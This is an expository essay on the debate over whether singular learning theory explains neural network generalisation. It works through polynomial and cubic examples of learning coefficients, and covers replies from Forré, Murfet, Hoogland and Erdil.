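Skalse argues from three premises that singular learning theory can't explain generalisation. The first is that to understand how a learning machine generalises, we must understand its inductive bias, meaning which of the functions that fit the data it tends to choose. The second is that a Bayesian machine's bias depends on the prior over its parameters and on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. The third is that singular learning theory abstracts away from both the prior and the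 map.

Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam disputes the last premise. He points out that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so it can't abstract away from the map. He also cites the λ/n result as a satisfying answer about generalisation in the Bayesian setting, and suggests that Skalse's real complaint is that deep learning researchers want to know about something else.

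Forré is right about the definition. The premise is more accurate about the general theorems, which hold for any analytic map that meets their conditions, but finding out which functions have a low λ requires calculating it for a particular map. The premise is also more accurate about the prior, since every smooth prior that is positive at the optimal parameters gives the same λ. Normal priors with standard deviations of 1 and 100 give the same λ, even though they can lead to very different predictions from a small sample.

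Skalse's first premise drew a different objection, about which kind of simplicity matters. He has in mind something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Murfet answers that λ measures how many bits it takes to refine a parameter that is already almost right. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the prior volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits. A function with a short program can take many bits to refine in one model and few in another. Skalse knew this and meant the example below to demonstrate it. He objects to the inference from a low λ to a simple function, and from there to good generalisation.

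Skalse also argues that theorems about infinite data add little, because classical learning theory already guarantees generalisation in that limit. The guarantee he cites uses the VC dimension, D, which is the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A classifier that minimises its training error needs on the order of D/ε² examples to come within ε of the best possible error rate, or about 200 million if D were 500,000 and ε were 0.05. Forré contrasts this kind of worst-case guarantee with λ/n, which describes the average case. In the digits example, an excess loss of 0.05 per image would require a λ of 2,500. So λ/n is more informative about the limit, but neither result shows that 50,000 images are enough for this network.

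### The 15-parameter polynomial

Skalse's example is a machine that learns polynomials of degree four, with products of parameters as coefficients. Up to the numbering of the parameters, it is

f(x) = θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄θ₅ + θ₆θ₇θ₈θ₉ x + θ₁₀θ₁₁θ₁₂ x² + θ₁₃θ₁₄ x³ + θ₁₅ x⁴.

In Skalse's example, the only data point is (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant function 1 the simplest, but claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. In his first version, the constant term had one parameter and the x⁴ term had five. A commenter objected that the constant function then had 14 free directions and by far the lowest λ, so Skalse swapped these numbers.

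However, λ is 5/2 for all five functions in both versions. Suppose that one of these functions is the truth, the noise is normal and the inputs take at least five different values. Then K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, so K and this sum have the same λ and m. If a coefficient's true value is 0, its squared error is the square of a product of k parameters, which has λ = ½ and m = k. If its true value is 1, its squared error is (product − 1)². The product has a nonzero slope wherever it equals 1, so this term has λ = ½ and m = 1. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so the five values of λ add up to 5/2.

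Only the multiplicity differs. The free energies of independent terms add, so their coefficients of log log n, m − 1 for each term, also add.

| True function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |

Counting free directions gives the wrong answer because moving in several of them at once can change the function. If the true function is x⁴ and the other 14 parameters are all zero, changing any one of them alone leaves the function unchanged, but changing θ₁₃ and θ₁₄ together adds an x³ term. Crossings like this, where sets of parameters that give the same function meet, add logarithmic factors to the volume. These factors raise m but don't change the exponent.

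Skalse's example therefore needs correcting as a claim about λ, but the bias he describes exists. To leading order, the penalty for x⁴ is lower than the penalty for the constant function 1 by 4 log log n, which is 7.7 at 1,000 observations. The exact difference is smaller: it is 3.4 if every parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2 and K equals the sum of the squared errors. At the relevant tolerance, x⁴ still has about 30 times as much prior volume as the constant function.

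If (1, 1) is the only input-output pair that ever occurs, even the multiplicity stops mattering. K is then ½(f(1) − 1)², and f(1) always has a slope of 1 in θ₁₅, so every parameter that fits has a local learning coefficient of ½ and a multiplicity of 1. The choice among the fitting functions then depends on how much prior probability the map gives each of them, which Skalse says determines generalisation from small samples.

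### A cleaner example

Two parameters are enough to make λ itself favour the less simple function. Let

f(x) = α³ + βx,

with normal noise of variance 1 and inputs that have mean 0 and variance 1. If the truth is the constant function 1, the best parameters are α = 1 and β = 0. The cube has a slope of 3 at α = 1, so K curves upward in both directions. This case is regular, and λ = 1. If the truth is f(x) = x, the best parameters are α = 0 and β = 1, and

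K = ½α⁶ + ½(β − 1)².

The first term contributes 1/6 and the second 1/2, so λ = 2/3. The function x has the lower penalty, although a constant is simpler by Skalse's standard. Under a uniform prior from −2 to 2 on both parameters, x has about 2.5n^(1/3) times as much prior volume near it as the constant 1. At 1,000 observations, that is about 25 times as much.

The parameterisation α + β³x describes the same straight lines but reverses the order, so the constant 1 has λ = 2/3 and x has λ = 1. Whether a low λ goes with a simple function therefore depends on the parameter-function map, as Skalse says.

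The example doesn't contradict the λ/n result. With α³ + βx, the expected error is 1/n when the truth is the constant 1 and 2/(3n) when it is x, so a Bayesian learns both, and learns x slightly faster. The bias is also easy to overcome. If the truth is 1, each observation adds 1 on average to its log-likelihood advantage over x. After ten observations that advantage averages 10, while the volume advantage of x is only about 1.7. A bias of this size matters when the data hardly distinguish the candidates, for example if every input is close to 1.

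In his reply to Skalse, Hoogland called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere in parameter space, while neural networks also have local ones. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and moving this hidden kink along the line doesn't change the function until it reaches the next kink. Simpler functions have more hidden kinks, so Hoogland expects them to have a lower λ relative to other functions in the same model. His objection doesn't apply to the cubic example, whose degeneracy is also local and occurs only at α = 0. But Hoogland's main claim is about neural networks, and Skalse agreed that it is probably true of them.

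Hoogland also suggested that λ might agree across model classes up to a constant, as Kolmogorov complexity does across programming languages. Skalse replied that this would be trivially true, because λ has a limited range within any one model. λ differs by at most 1/3 between the cubic example and its reversed version, yet the two versions rank the functions 1 and x in opposite orders.

### What would connect λ to simplicity

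Another commenter argued from the structure of neural networks that a network more easily learns functions a smaller network could compute than functions that need its full width. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the model has four, one unit is redundant, so λ is lower than it would be if the true function needed all four. Watanabe's tanh experiment is an example, and so is reduced rank regression, where a lower true rank means a lower λ.

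Skalse asked whether this assumes that a neural network's bias matches the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks are a good match for the processes that generate real data. That substantive assumption is the part of the answer to Murfet's second puzzle that no theorem about singular models supplies.

Skalse's own explanation needs a similar step. He argues that low-complexity functions take up exponentially more of a network's parameter space, so a random parameter setting computes a function f with probability roughly 2^(−C), where C is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. Training then resembles drawing at random from the parameters that fit the data. Singular learning theory could add the assumptions that networks have this bias and that a low λ goes with simplicity. Skalse thinks both are probably true, but that adding them would make the theory's machinery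 unnecessary.

One reply to Skalse points out that half of this bias is almost automatic. We can describe a function by giving the map from parameters to functions and then the function's location in parameter space. If the function occupies a share s of the space, the location takes about −log₂ s bits, and the whole description can't be shorter than the function's complexity C. So if the map is simple, s can't exceed 2^(−C) by more than a constant factor. This bound holds for polynomials as well as neural networks. It stops complex functions from taking up much space, but doesn't ensure that simple ones do. Neural networks could differ from polynomials by leaving fewer useful simple functions with a tiny share, but neither the coding argument nor Watanabe's theorems establish that.

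### Whether counting parameters would be enough

Algebraic geometry may seem unnecessary if the explanation is only how many parameter settings compute each function. Ege Erdil raised this concern in *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023). He treats parameters as finite strings of bits and defines a function's complexity as minus the logarithm of the share of parameter settings that compute it. A learner that weighs each setting by how well it fits then favours functions with many settings. Erdil asked what the full theory predicts that this account doesn't. A commenter noted that the idea of a degenerate map from parameters to functions, with a bias towards simple functions, goes back to the 1990s.

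Murfet replied that the volume definition of λ is essentially equivalent to Erdil's count, and that resolution of singularities is needed only to compute λ. Another commenter gave the example f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with loss θ₁²θ₂². Every point where θ₁ or θ₂ is zero gives the same function, so Erdil's measure doesn't distinguish between these points, whereas singular learning theory predicts that the posterior will concentrate near the origin. Erdil answered that the count captures the same effect if nearly identical functions are grouped together, and asked why anyone interested in generalisation would need to know which of several equivalent parameters a network has.

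Erdil's objection is good if the aim is to predict which function a network learns. But, as he acknowledges, a count at one fixed resolution leaves out how the volumes change as the resolution gets finer. λ measures that change, and the λ/n learning curve depends on it. In the cubic example, counting at the resolution appropriate to 1,000 observations would give 25 times as many parameters near x as near the constant 1. It wouldn't show that the ratio grows like n^(1/3), or that x has an expected error a third lower.

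Erdil also observes that if generalisation depended on smoothness, it should have suffered when engineers began storing parameters with fewer digits. But the volume argument doesn't require smoothness at every scale. Rounding makes little difference as long as it changes the loss by much less than 1/n, because n observations are too few to reveal a change that small.

### A narrower claim

The discussion with Skalse led some of the theory's advocates to qualify what they say about generalisation. Murfet said he had met people who thought the theory had already explained why neural networks generalise, and accepted that introductory posts hadn't done enough to prevent that misunderstanding. He thinks the theory is mainly valuable for understanding how structure emerges during training. Carroll defended his post, saying its claim was about the capacity to generalise. He expects λ and Kolmogorov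 complexity to be reasonably well correlated in practice, but says he doesn't know enough about Kolmogorov complexity to go further.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, says that the theory "solves in quotes" the problem of how Bayesian learners generalise to new data from the training distribution. He adds the "in quotes" because of the conditions on the limit. He thinks the deeper answer is that neural networks generalise because they learn algorithms of low complexity, and he describes λ as similar to the length of a program. He gives the example of a ReLU unit whose input is always negative. The unit always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value, and a network that doesn't use the unit has a lower λ.

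This supports a link between λ and the number of units a network uses, as in the tanh experiment. It doesn't show that neural networks can compute the functions behind natural data with few units, or that λ ranks whole algorithms as program length would. The cubic example rules out such a ranking for singular models in general, so an argument that it holds for neural networks has to rely on something specific to them.

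The λ/n result also does not cover data from a different distribution, on which two networks with the same training loss may behave differently. Hoogland proposes starting with small shifts, such as giving computer code slightly more weight in the training data, and calculating how fast a property of the network changes as the shift begins. He calls this rate a susceptibility. It gives a first-order approximation, which is reliable only for small shifts, so he suggests calculating higher-order terms for larger ones.
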